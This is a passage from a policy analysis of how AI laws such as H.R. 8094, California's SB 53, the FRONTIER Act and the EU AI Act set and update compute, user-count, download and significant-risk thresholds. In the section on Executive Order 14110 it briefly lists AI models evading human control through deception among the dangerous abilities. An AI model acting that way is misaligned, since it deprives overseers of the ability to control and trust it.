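| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold covers more new models each year than the year before. The median estimates are that about 22 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. If the forecast for 2026 is right, the Commission's 36-person evaluation unit already has about two models per staff member.

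Early counts are close to the forecast. Epoch AI's database had 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23, and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace it would have had about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the median forecast. But Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 model to its actual value, which made that year easier to get right. They also checked the method against 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% range. That check is weaker support than it sounds, because they had chosen their assumptions using data from the same years.

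There seems to be no comparable count for late 2026. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 may well be too high. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models are below that level, and the forecast assumes that developers still spread compute across large and small models as they did before 2024. If they now use more of it for experiments or for running models, fewer models will cross the threshold. But the database includes only notable models, which biases the forecast downwards, though Kumar and Manning expect this to matter little near the frontier. It also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, which SB 53 covers.

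As the number of models above a fixed threshold grows, the regulator may have too many to oversee, yet the threshold can still miss models that pose a risk. On Kumar and Manning's medians, 81 models would be above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the central estimate, a newcomer could by then match a 10^26 model of September 2025 with about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the compute, and stay exempt.

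### A threshold that moves with the largest model

A relative threshold covers models close in size to the largest one yet trained. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator sets the threshold for three months at a time. It covers any model trained in that period that is at least a tenth the size of the largest model that existed at the start.

The best argument for this is a steady workload. The forecast median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year, while the number above 10^25 rises from 45 to 165. A simplified version of their model shows why. Let *s* be the largest run's share of the year's training compute. Models within a factor of ten of it share about 90% of the compute and, if their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, average about 39% of its size. The number of such models is then roughly:

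N ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.39 × s) ≈ 2.3 ÷ s

The formula no longer includes total compute, so growth in computing power doesn't change the answer. Kumar and Manning's middle value for *s* is about 16%, which gives 14 or 15 models. If the largest run took 6% of all training compute, the number would be 38, and at 40% it would be six. Their forecast is steady because they assume *s* has no trend after 2024. If more companies learn to train at the largest scale, *s* will fall and the regulator's workload will grow. Past data give some support for the steady forecast. Between 2020 and 2023 the observed number went from 7 to 19, 16 and 11, while the number of models above 10^24 went from none to 19.

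A relative threshold is a poor fit for a law about catastrophic risk because it can only rise as larger models are trained. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold of a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, covers a new model trained with 10^26 operations. If Anthropic then trains the model of 1.5 × 10^27 operations that Nesov expects, the threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^26 and an identical new model is exempt, though it is just as dangerous. By training this larger model, Anthropic would have exempted most models of the size it released in 2026.

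This would be acceptable if a model's danger came mainly from being ahead of everyone else's, since defenders can use leading models too and may have adapted to the older ones. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the existence of a stronger model doesn't reduce that danger, so this would not be acceptable. Kumar and Manning likewise say the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier.

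A relative threshold also makes one company's duties depend on a figure that another company keeps secret. If outside estimates put the largest model at 5 × 10^26 with a threefold error either way, the threshold could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. The regulator would have to collect the figures confidentially and publish a single number. A developer could rely on that number for only three months, and it may have to plan a large training run further ahead than that.

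### Keeping 10^26, lowering it or dropping compute

The main reason to keep 10^26 is stability. Three states use the number, and companies have already checked whether they exceed it. It also leaves out nearly all small developers and still identifies most of the right companies, though it misses some of their models. A legislature could cover those models by changing developers' duties. If SB 53 required reports on all of a frontier developer's most capable models, whatever their compute, it would cover the efficient Claude models without covering any more companies. This would be the least disruptive fix, and it would work until a company reaches the frontier without ever training a model above 10^26.

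Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would guard against that and match the EU's figure, so a company could do one calculation for both laws. At the central rate of efficiency gains, 10^25 operations with December 2026 methods produce about what 10^26 produced in September 2024. The change would undo a little over two years of drift, though the figure could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months, depending on how fast methods have improved.

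The drawback of a 10^25 threshold is that it also covers old and inefficient models. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and is now far behind the frontier. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model. If AB 1 keeps that wording, it could cover a company because of a model the company trained years ago. This would do little harm because the most important duties concern new models, but a drafter could prevent it by counting only training that began after a certain date.

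Dropping compute makes sense if the number of training operations will soon be a poor measure of a model's ability. The law could instead rely on a company's size or spending, the number of people who use its models, or direct tests of what the models can do. A company can't escape a spending test by learning to train a dangerous model with only 10^24 operations. But spending and revenue don't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and ability tests give results only after training. A consumer law can drop compute more easily, since user numbers already measure what it is meant to address.

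An early version of SB 1047 kept a compute threshold but tried to account for better training methods. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it also covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the developer expected it to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. This rule has the advantage of fixing the level of ability, so nobody has to keep revising the number. But in July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so companies would have had to compare their plans with a model that might not have existed. A drafter in 2026 could name a set of test scores instead, but the threshold would then be an ability test, and the developer would have to predict the scores before training.

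For a law about catastrophic risk, a compute threshold of 10^25 operations with a company-size test looks like the best of these options in December 2026. It covers the efficient models at the frontier, and the size test spares small firms most of the cost. But the threshold will become less effective over time for the same reason 10^26 did, so whoever adopts it should also decide who will update it.

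### The FTC's power under H.R. 8094

H.R. 8094 lets the FTC raise or lower the bill's thresholds by regulation after consulting the Commerce Department, the federal standards institute NIST and the White House science office. The only standard is what the FTC "considers appropriate." The FTC must review the bill's disclosure requirements every year, but not the thresholds. It could legally leave the compute threshold at 10^26 for a decade, or raise it to 10^30 and so disable the compute test.

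The updating clause also contains a drafting slip. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, it gives the FTC power over four numbers and matches each with one of the tests in subparagraph (A):

| Number the FTC may update | Test the clause refers to | What that test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly output instances | (A)(i) | Performance at tasks that pose a significant risk |
| Monthly users | (A)(ii) | Monthly users |
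| Monthly downloads | (A)(iii) | Monthly downloads |
| Computing power | (A)(iv) | Training compute |

The last three match, but (A)(i) is the significant-risk test and contains no number of outputs to update. Most likely, (A)(i) once covered models that produced a certain number of answers or images a month, and somebody replaced that test without correcting the clause.

Read literally, the power over (A)(i) does nothing, because the FTC can't "update" a number of outputs that doesn't exist. An FTC that wanted to narrow the risk test might argue that Congress meant it to add a minimum number, which would exempt a dangerous but little-used model. The word "update" makes that reading weak, but a company with such a model would have a reason to try it. The more practical problem is that the clause gives the FTC no way to revise the risk test as models change, although this test will probably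 need revision most. Congress could delete the reference to outputs, or replace it with a power to specify and update the tasks and performance levels that meet (A)(i).

### Other ways to revise the number

California leaves the decision to its legislature. The earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition, but only the legislature could have extended it to "less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier", according to *SB 53 FAQs*, another Effective Altruism Forum post. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of the Attorney General's power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The committee had proposed a similar power in 2024, in amendments to SB 1047 that would have let a new state body update the definition from 2027, according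 to its *SB 1047* analysis.

That leaves the yearly recommendation from the California Department of Technology, which must aim for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law's threshold is therefore a fixed number, although the definition is meant to follow the frontier. The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so a federal statute that set the threshold at 10^26 would make it harder to recommend 10^25.

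The first report, due by 1 January 2027, may already be out of date. The department said it would review only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's framework and McCandlish's statement about Claude all came after that date. AB 1 was introduced more than three weeks before the report was due. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and at the central rate of efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of three in the meantime.

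Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This conflicts with the bill's own criteria, under which the thresholds should cover the models that present catastrophic risk and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found that dangerous models were appearing at 5 × 10^25, they could not lawfully lower the threshold to cover them.

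Any change must also wait 180 days after publication. A waiting period normally gives newly covered companies time to prepare, but an increase can only release companies, so here the wait just makes those companies comply for another six months. The clause also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of section 2, where the definitions are numbered. The letters match the order of the definitions (l, the twelfth letter, stands for definition 12), so a court could easily work out what the U.S. House of Representatives text means. If anyone took the misprinted threshold of 260 operations literally, the Under Secretary could at least use the power to increase it to correct the error.

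In the EU, Article 51 directs the Commission to raise or lower the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A delegated act is a regulation the Commission adopts under a power the legislature has given it. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for an extension. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

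| Law or bill | Who changes the number | Direction | Timetable | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | FTC, by regulation | Either | None | Must consult other agencies |
| SB 53, as enacted | Legislature | Either | Yearly recommendations | Needs a new law |
| SB 53, earlier version | Attorney General, by regulation | Either | From January 2027 | Could not reach small developers or those far behind |
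| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years | 180-day wait; must fit catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Commission, by delegated act | Either | When necessary | Parliament or Council can block it |

### Speed, legal certainty and capture

A yearly review of the number is about right. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a threshold is out of date by a factor of 2.8 after a year. That is about the error in the best outside estimates of a model's compute, so revising the number every few months would achieve little. After two years the factor is eight, nearly as large as the gap between the American and European thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's two-year interval would therefore be too long even if the Under Secretary could lower the number.

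A legislature could also write a schedule into the law, for instance by halving the threshold every January unless the regulator decides otherwise. Companies would then know the number years in advance. A threshold that started at 10^26 would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. The right figure would be about 4 × 10^24 if the true halving time is eight months and 1.7 × 10^25 if it is 14 months, so the schedule would be off by less than a factor of three in both cases. If the five-month estimate is right, however, the schedule would fall far behind.

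Companies mainly need to know the threshold before they commit to a training run. A rule that applies only to runs begun after it takes effect would meet that need, but it would exempt some models already in training. H.R. 8094 sets no waiting period for a new threshold. Its 90-day delay covers the disclosure rules, so the FTC would normally have to wait only the 30 days that federal law requires for most regulations before a threshold change took effect.

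Capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to bind them, is possible under every arrangement. A regulator that sets the number will depend on the developers' own figures and hear from them more than from anyone else. Legislatures are also at risk. Opponents of SB 53 persuaded California's legislature to remove the Attorney General's power, and Anthropic drafted federal text for congressional offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that some of those offices had asked for the text, that his team went beyond its task and that he had not read the text himself.

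The wording of the power to change the threshold can limit regulatory capture more than the choice of who holds it. H.R. 8094 gives the FTC no criteria, so critics would find it hard to show that a change was improper. The FRONTIER Act has good criteria but lets the threshold move only in the direction companies would usually want. The struck version of SB 53 had the better design because it let an official move the threshold either way but ruled out covering small developers, the result opponents feared most. Congress could give the FTC the same kind of power in a law that requires a published annual review, states which developers the threshold should reach, and exempts training runs already under way.

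## Counting monthly users and downloads

A user test can cover a popular chatbot whose training compute is far below any compute threshold. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defines a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it. The study treats reach as a source of risk separate from the model's abilities.

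They are concerned about bias and error in ordinary use. A chatbot might favor one side on political questions, write stories with gender stereotypes or give misleading answers about climate change. One slanted answer has little effect, but the same slant in millions of conversations can change what a society believes. Suppose a model wrongly discourages one in 500 people who ask whether they qualify for a loan. A bank that tried the model on 1,000 customers would see about two cases and might attribute them to chance. If 5 million people asked, the model would mislead 10,000 of them.

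Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. But they think its harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are. They also acknowledge that a reach test brings in more companies, requires a regulator that understands bias as well as security, and could dilute a law meant for the most dangerous models. The last objection is weak in the case of H.R. 8094, which is largely a consumer law.

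### From 30,000 users to 10 million

H.R. 8094's user test and download test each require more than 10 million a month. The bill counts users "in aggregate", including those of "second party entities that use such model", which are presumably the developer's customers.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, which Beyer introduced with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, set far lower thresholds. It covered a provider whose model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs, such as texts or images, a month. It had no download test. The user threshold has since risen by a factor of 333.

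The output test was the stricter of the two in practice, because 30,000 users would exceed it with four requests each. A company whose 1,000 employees each asked five questions a day for 21 working days would generate 105,000 outputs. H.R. 8094 dropped this test, which was subparagraph (A)(i) of the 2023 definition. The reference to output numbers in the newer bill's updating clause is left over from it.

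The 2023 bill's usage thresholds were low, but they applied only to models that also met a risk test. The bill defined a foundation model as one that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. H.R. 8094 is broader because it covers a model on the basis of either risk or usage.

The sponsors don't seem to have explained the increase. Their 2023 press release, in Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), promises to "protect small deployers and researchers", and the 2026 release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs repeats the phrase. The higher number fits that promise better, since a very small start-up can have 30,000 users. Beyer came closest to giving a reason in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026),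 where he says the sponsors had many conversations with the model companies and tried to "minimize objections". The companies may have asked for a higher number, but he didn't say so.

### Who counts as a user

H.R. 8094 defines "minor", "senior" and "small business" but not "user". Most of this gap is filled by *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model statute by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House. It counts "distinct natural U.S. persons" who start at least one logged-in session or API call with the developer's system in a calendar month. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another company's model.) The threshold is an average of 25 million users a month over the previous twelve months, adding together similar products and affiliated companies. If minors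 might foreseeably use its products, a developer that meets the threshold must publish a specification of how its models should behave.

The definition settles several questions that H.R. 8094 leaves open, including which countries' users count. A chatbot with 40 million users in China and 50,000 in the United States meets the H.R. 8094 threshold if the count is worldwide, but has almost no users under Ball's definition. A U.S.-only count makes more sense for an American consumer law, though Ball's draft doesn't make clear whether "U.S. persons" means citizens or everyone in the country.

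Coverage also depends on the period over which users are averaged. Suppose a new app gains 2 million users every month. It passes 10 million in its sixth month. Its six-month average passes 10 million in the eighth month, and its twelve-month average only in the eleventh, when it has 22 million users (counting the months before launch as zero). Averaging therefore delays disclosure for the products that are spreading fastest, but it also keeps out a company that normally has 4 million users and has 16 million in one unusual month. H.R. 8094 specifies only "monthly", so one such month might be enough, and the bill doesn't provide for what happens when the number falls again. A six-month average looks like a fair compromise.

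Ball counts only logged-in sessions, which makes counting easier but misses people who use a chatbot without an account. A company could also reduce its count by making accounts optional. Röttger and colleagues would count people without accounts by internet address, which is less accurate because one person may use several addresses. They would also require more than one request a month, to exclude people who try a model only once.

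Neither approach counts people who are affected by a model but don't use it. Suppose 400 employers use a model to screen 12 million job applicants. Its users are the recruiters, perhaps a few thousand people, so the applicants aren't counted. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave out such indirect exposure because including it would count nearly everyone online as exposed to the big models. That is reasonable for chatbots, but the sponsors of H.R. 8094 justify the bill partly by citing decisions on loans and housing, where the person at risk is usually the applicant. The user test will often miss models used for such decisions unless the FTC defines "user" more broadly than its ordinary meaning.

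The test also applies to a model, while companies usually count the users of a service. A chatbot may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and its developer may replace both within months. A developer could also move half of a service's 18 million users to a slightly different version and argue that it now offers two models with 9 million users each. Ball's draft prevents this by adding up the users of similar offerings. H.R. 8094 would need a similar provision.

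### Users of customers' products

Developers know least about the people who use their customers' products. If a travel company builds an assistant on a developer's model, the developer sees one customer account and requests that might come from 500 travellers or 5 million. Röttger and colleagues conclude that counting API accounts would underestimate reach, sometimes substantially. Ball's definition would probably undercount users too, because the travel company's server makes the API call and the traveller has no session with the developer.

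H.R. 8094 includes these users but gives the developer no way to learn how many there are. The developer could use its contracts to require customers to report the number. But a customer that gets the model through a cloud company may have no contract with the developer, and it is unclear whether a customer's customer is still a "second party".

Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering models to more than some minimum number of users report its monthly user count for each model to the regulator, which would then add up the counts. They expect the minimum to be in the thousands of users, so hundreds of companies would have to report. Regulators could start collecting reports several months before choosing the main threshold, because there is very little public data on which to base one. The proposal is sound, but it puts a reporting duty on many companies that the main law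 would not otherwise cover. Surveying the public instead wouldn't work, because people rarely know which model they are using.

H.R. 8094 counts the 10 million users by model and covers anyone who provides services from such a model. A two-person company whose app has 3,000 users therefore becomes a covered entity if the app runs on a model with 50 million users elsewhere. The company's duties would be light, mostly linking to the original developer's disclosures, but it cannot check the model's total number of users. This is an odd result for a bill meant to protect small deployers. Drafters could avoid it by also requiring a minimum number of users for the provider itself.

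### How other laws set the number

| Law or draft | Threshold | Who counts | Where | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | Over 10 million | "Users", undefined, including those of customers' products | Not stated | "Monthly" |
| 2023 version | Over 30,000 users, or over 100,000 outputs | Same | Not stated | "Monthly" |
| Ball's draft | At least 25 million | Distinct people with a logged-in session or API call | United States | Twelve-month average |
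| California SB 942 | Over 1 million | "Visitors or users" | System must be publicly accessible in California | "Monthly" |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million | Anyone exposed to the service's content | EU | Six-month average |
| EU AI Act | At least 10,000, as a presumption | Registered business users | EU | None |

California's SB 942, enacted in 2024, requires providers of popular generative AI systems to help people recognise AI-made images, video and audio. It covers systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users, a tenth of the threshold in H.R. 8094. Counting visitors includes people without accounts, but the law does not specify whether all one million must be in California.

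Under the EU AI Act, reach is one of several factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. According to a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users, though the Act gives no figure for these.

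Counting businesses partly solves the problem of counting people who use a model through another company's product. A developer knows how many business accounts it has, and if 10,000 businesses have 1,000 customers each, the model may reach 10 million people whom the developer can't count. But a consumer chatbot with 100 million users and no business customers would not trigger the presumption. Business users can also be hard to identify. In June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled a decision about Meta's Marketplace under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, partly because the Commission's method of identifying business users no longer suited the platform, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*.

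### How the EU has settled counting disputes

The Digital Services Act gives the best evidence of what happens when a user count has legal consequences. It puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. Services must publish their user numbers every six months, so the Commission can check them before designating a service for those duties. H.R. 8094 has no such requirement.

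The retailer Zalando brought the most important case. It sells its own goods and hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform. The Commission counted all of its 83 million users, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' products (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025). Zalando has appealed. As of July 2026, the European Commission's list of designated services shows 74.5 million users for Zalando's retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. The second figure is well below the 45 million threshold, so whether Zalando is designated depends on which count is used.

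The judgment also settled whom a service must count. Garot's legal analysis of the cases, *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, reports that exposure to a platform's content alone is enough, so a service can't leave out people who haven't registered, bought anything or accepted cookies. It should avoid counting anyone twice and should exclude bots where possible, but it need not track its users to do so. The court accepted that this broad definition might produce overestimates. It considered them harmless where the only question is whether a service exceeds a threshold, whereas underestimates would defeat the law's purpose.

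Large platforms pay an annual fee that depends on their user numbers, which the Commission had estimated using data from two analytics companies, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Meta and TikTok challenged their fees. The court allowed the use of outside data but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had attached its counting method to each decision instead of adopting it through a formal general rule. The court kept the fees in effect for up to twelve months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission has appealed. Garot reads the judgments as requiring a single method for every purpose under the law.

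Outside data has also caused disputes. Pornhub reported fewer than 45 million users, but the Commission found the figure unreliable and used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA* reports that Pornhub wants Similarweb's methods to face the same scrutiny as its own. In July 2024 Similarweb revised its figures for another site, Stripchat, and the new figures put it clearly below the threshold. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* notes that the Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, after the site had spent a full year below 45 million users. Stripchat is still suing to have the original designation annulled, which could let it recover its fees.

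An American drafter can learn from both the Commission's wins and its losses. The FTC should publish one counting method before it tells any company that it is covered. Ball's draft expressly lets the FTC set the method. H.R. 8094 doesn't, so a company could challenge whatever method the FTC chose, and since 2024 American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Zalando rule is also worth copying. If a company can't separate the users who count from those who don't, all of them should count, which gives the company a reason to keep good records.

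### A worked example with overlapping users

Suppose a developer's chatbot has 6 million monthly users, and three customers have built apps on the same model, each with 2 million monthly users. Adding these counts gives 12 million, which is above the threshold in H.R. 8094, but some people may use more than one of these products.

| Counting rule and overlap | Result | Over 10 million? |
|---|---|---|
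| Add up all four products | 12 million | Yes |
| Count each person once; no overlap | 12 million | Yes |
| Count each person once; a quarter of each app's users also use the chatbot | 10.5 million | Yes |
| Count each person once; half of each app's users also use the chatbot | 9 million | No |
| Count each person once; all the apps' users also use the chatbot | 6 million | No |
| Count chatbot users and API accounts | 6,000,003 | No |

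The rows with partial overlap assume that nobody uses two of the apps. If each person is counted only once, the model no longer qualifies when the overlap reaches 2 million.

The words "in aggregate" in H.R. 8094 could mean either the simple sum or a count of distinct people. Nobody in the example can easily count distinct people, because the four companies would have to compare their customer lists. That would raise privacy problems, and competitors would be reluctant to do it. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That may be true of a model with 300 million users, but not of one this close to the threshold.

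The simple sum is the better rule for a disclosure law. Each company removes duplicates from its own records, and the regulator adds the totals. This rule will sometimes cover a model with 9 million real users, but the threshold is too imprecise for that to matter much. It matters more that all four companies, including the three app makers, are covered once the model passes the threshold.

### Why download counts mislead

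Developers who release a model for others to download and run can't see who uses it afterwards, so a download count looks like a natural substitute for a user count.

Hugging Face, the main site for such models, publishes the usual figures, and its standard count covers the last 30 days, according to a thread on its forum, *Model download statistics*. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site records a download whenever software requests certain files, often a small configuration file, even if the request only checks a file's details without fetching it. If a company starts 1,000 new cloud machines a day and each one fetches the model, it can add 30,000 downloads a month. About 330 such companies would take a model to 10 million downloads, possibly without any member of the public using it.

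Hugging Face doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user from its download counts. To identify unique downloaders, a publisher needs detailed logs, which the site's *Publisher Analytics* lists as a paid add-on for business customers. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post from the site's research group, yjernite recommends treating the counts as noisy and lists other sources of error, such as spam, locally stored copies and virtual machines whose internet addresses change.

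Download counts can also be too low. If someone's software fetches the model's parameters but skips the file that the site tracks, the download isn't counted, according to answers in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Other sites may host copies, known as mirrors, whose downloads the developer never sees. Volunteers also publish compressed versions that run on ordinary laptops, and H.R. 8094 doesn't specify whether these count as the same model. If the original has 4 million monthly downloads and 20 compressed copies have 400,000 each, the total is 12 million with the copies included and 4 million without them.

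A single download can also serve a huge number of people. If a company downloads a model once, puts it on its own servers and offers it to 15 million customers, the download count rises by one. The user test would cover this model, but only if someone counts the company's users.

The condition that a user "typically" downloads the model once seems meant to screen out automated traffic. But if each person downloads a model once and keeps it, monthly downloads measure its new users rather than its total users. A model that 50 million people installed last year and another million install each month would fall below the threshold despite having five times as many users as it requires. A running total would work better, perhaps limited to the last two years to leave out abandoned models. Röttger and colleagues reject public download counts altogether as a measure of reach, because nobody can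 tell from them how many people use a model in a given period or in which country.

### What the download test still covers

H.R. 8094 exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the phrase, and models that people download are the most likely to qualify. Ball's draft distinguishes open-source release, in which a developer publishes the parameters, code and training data under a recognised licence, from open-weights release, in which only the parameters need be available. If the FTC limited the exemption to open-source release in this sense, models such as Meta's Llama would still be subject to the test, because Meta published their parameters but not their training data. This is the better reading for a law about training data, since it exempts only developers who have already disclosed theirs.

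If downloadable parameters and a permissive licence were enough to exempt a model, the download test would cover only models with restrictive licences and closed models that run on people's own devices. In 2025, for instance, Apple described a model of about 3 billion parameters for its phones and computers. On-device models are a reason to keep the test, because the company may not record how often people use them. But a phone maker could argue that a model delivered in a software update isn't a "download instance", so a drafter should mention installation as well.

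The bill also excludes some of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which are small tools for comparing or sorting text. They have far fewer than a billion parameters, the bill's minimum for a foundation model. The bill says only that a foundation model must "generally" meet that minimum, so size alone might not exclude these tools, but they also aren't built for a wide range of outputs.

### Which services pass

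ChatGPT clearly meets the user test. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. According to Search Engine Journal, this figure is approximate and covers only ChatGPT's search function, for the six months to 31 March 2026. It is still almost 16 times the threshold in H.R. 8094. On 31 August ChatGPT became the first generative AI service subject to the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

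Google's Gemini and Meta AI also pass. Google reported more than 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in October 2025, and Meta reported a billion for its assistant in May 2025. Microsoft reported more than 100 million for its Copilot products in July 2025, and many of those people would count as users of the OpenAI models that Copilot runs on. These are the companies' own worldwide figures for services, not for individual models. But a model that handles requests from 2% of Gemini's users in a month has at least 13 million monthly users.

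A platform's total number of users is poor evidence of how many people use the AI inside it. X has 115.1 million monthly users in the EU, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use its chatbot, Grok. The Commission separated a feature's users from the platform's when it designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of the users of one feature, Channels (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). Google Search has 364 million EU users and shows many of them an AI-written summary they didn't ask for. A rule based on exposure would count everyone shown a summary as a user of the underlying model, but Röttger and colleagues' definition might not, since these people typed their question into a search engine.

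It is harder to tell from public figures whether Claude meets a user threshold, because many people use it through other companies' software. Anthropic's own count would leave them out, and the companies that could supply the missing numbers have no duty to do so.

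## Writing and applying a significant-risk test

A model can have few users and modest training compute and still be very good at breaking into other people's computers. H.R. 8094's significant-risk test is meant to cover such models. It is the only one of the bill's four tests based directly on danger, and the only one without a numerical threshold.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the test covers a provider whose model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance". Only some tasks count, namely those that "could pose a significant risk" in one of five areas: civil rights, consumer protection, public health or safety, the nation's economic security, and security in general.

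"Exhibits" is more sensibly read as covering what a model can do, whether or not anyone has checked. If it covered only abilities that someone had observed, the law would reward developers for not testing. It is also unclear whether a chatbot "exhibits" the ability to write malware if it could do so but refuses. The bill's clause on such safeguards provides only that a model with them is still a *foundation model*, which was already clear. Moving the clause to the risk test would settle the question.

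The phrase "could be easily modified" doesn't specify who would make the change or how much they could spend. Further training with 10^22 operations costs about $14,000 at $2 an hour for each H100 chip, which a company could easily afford but most hobbyists would struggle to pay. If the developer keeps the model's parameters private, outsiders can modify the model only through whatever fine-tuning service the developer offers, though the developer can still modify it directly. The phrase might also cover giving the model better tools or instructions, which costs almost nothing.

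"High levels of performance" needs a comparison. Suppose a model finds 30% of the flaws in a program, an expert finds 50% and a novice finds 2%. The model's performance is high compared with the novice's but low compared with the expert's. If the comparison is with other models, the standard rises every year, and a model could stop qualifying without becoming less dangerous.

H.R. 8094's wording ties the risk to the task, so the FTC would not have to show that the model makes anyone more dangerous than they already were. A model that is very good at explaining a standard chemistry textbook might therefore qualify. California's drafters were more careful. *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes an early draft of that bill, which counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. SB 53 leaves out risks from information that people can already find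 elsewhere in much the same form.

### What changed from the 2023 executive order

Most of the wording comes from Executive Order 14110, the source of the 10^26 figure. The order used that wording to define a "dual-use foundation model" and gave three examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to design or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

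| Element | Executive Order 14110 | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Tens of billions of parameters | "Generally" one billion |
| Degree of risk | "Serious" | "Significant" |
| Link between task and risk | Tasks that "pose" it | Tasks that "could pose" it |
| What is at risk | Security, national economic security, national public health or safety | The same, plus consumer protection and civil rights |
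| Examples | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | None |
| Model with safeguards | Still a dual-use model | Still a foundation model |

Almost every change makes the test broader. "Significant" is probably a lower standard than "serious", which Beyer's 2023 bill had kept, although neither word has a fixed legal meaning. Losing the examples may matter more, because H.R. 8094 gives lawyers nothing to compare a task with, whereas under the order they could ask whether it was roughly as dangerous as automated hacking.

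The new grounds also fit the rest of the sentence badly. High performance is the right criterion for misuse, because a model that writes scam messages or identifies anonymous critics from their writing style does more damage the better it works. But a model that screens job applicants does more damage when it works badly, for instance by marking down women. Read literally, the test may miss a biased screening model while covering an accurate one. A drafter worried about biased decisions should cover models that companies use or sell for hiring, lending and housing, however well they perform.

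The order used the 10^26 threshold, not this definition, to decide who had to report, and the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 kept that threshold. Officials therefore never had to show that a particular company's model met the definition. H.R. 8094 would make meeting the definition enough on its own for coverage, although there is no record of how the definition works in practice.

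### The case for testing ability

If a law is about what models can do, the obvious approach is to test for that. Bommasani and colleagues compare such testing to American limits on lead in children's products, where the law sets a maximum of 100 parts per million and a laboratory measures the lead directly.

An ability test also keeps working as training methods improve. If a developer learns to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the model falls below a compute threshold, as some of the best models of 2026 did, but it would score the same on a test of hacking.

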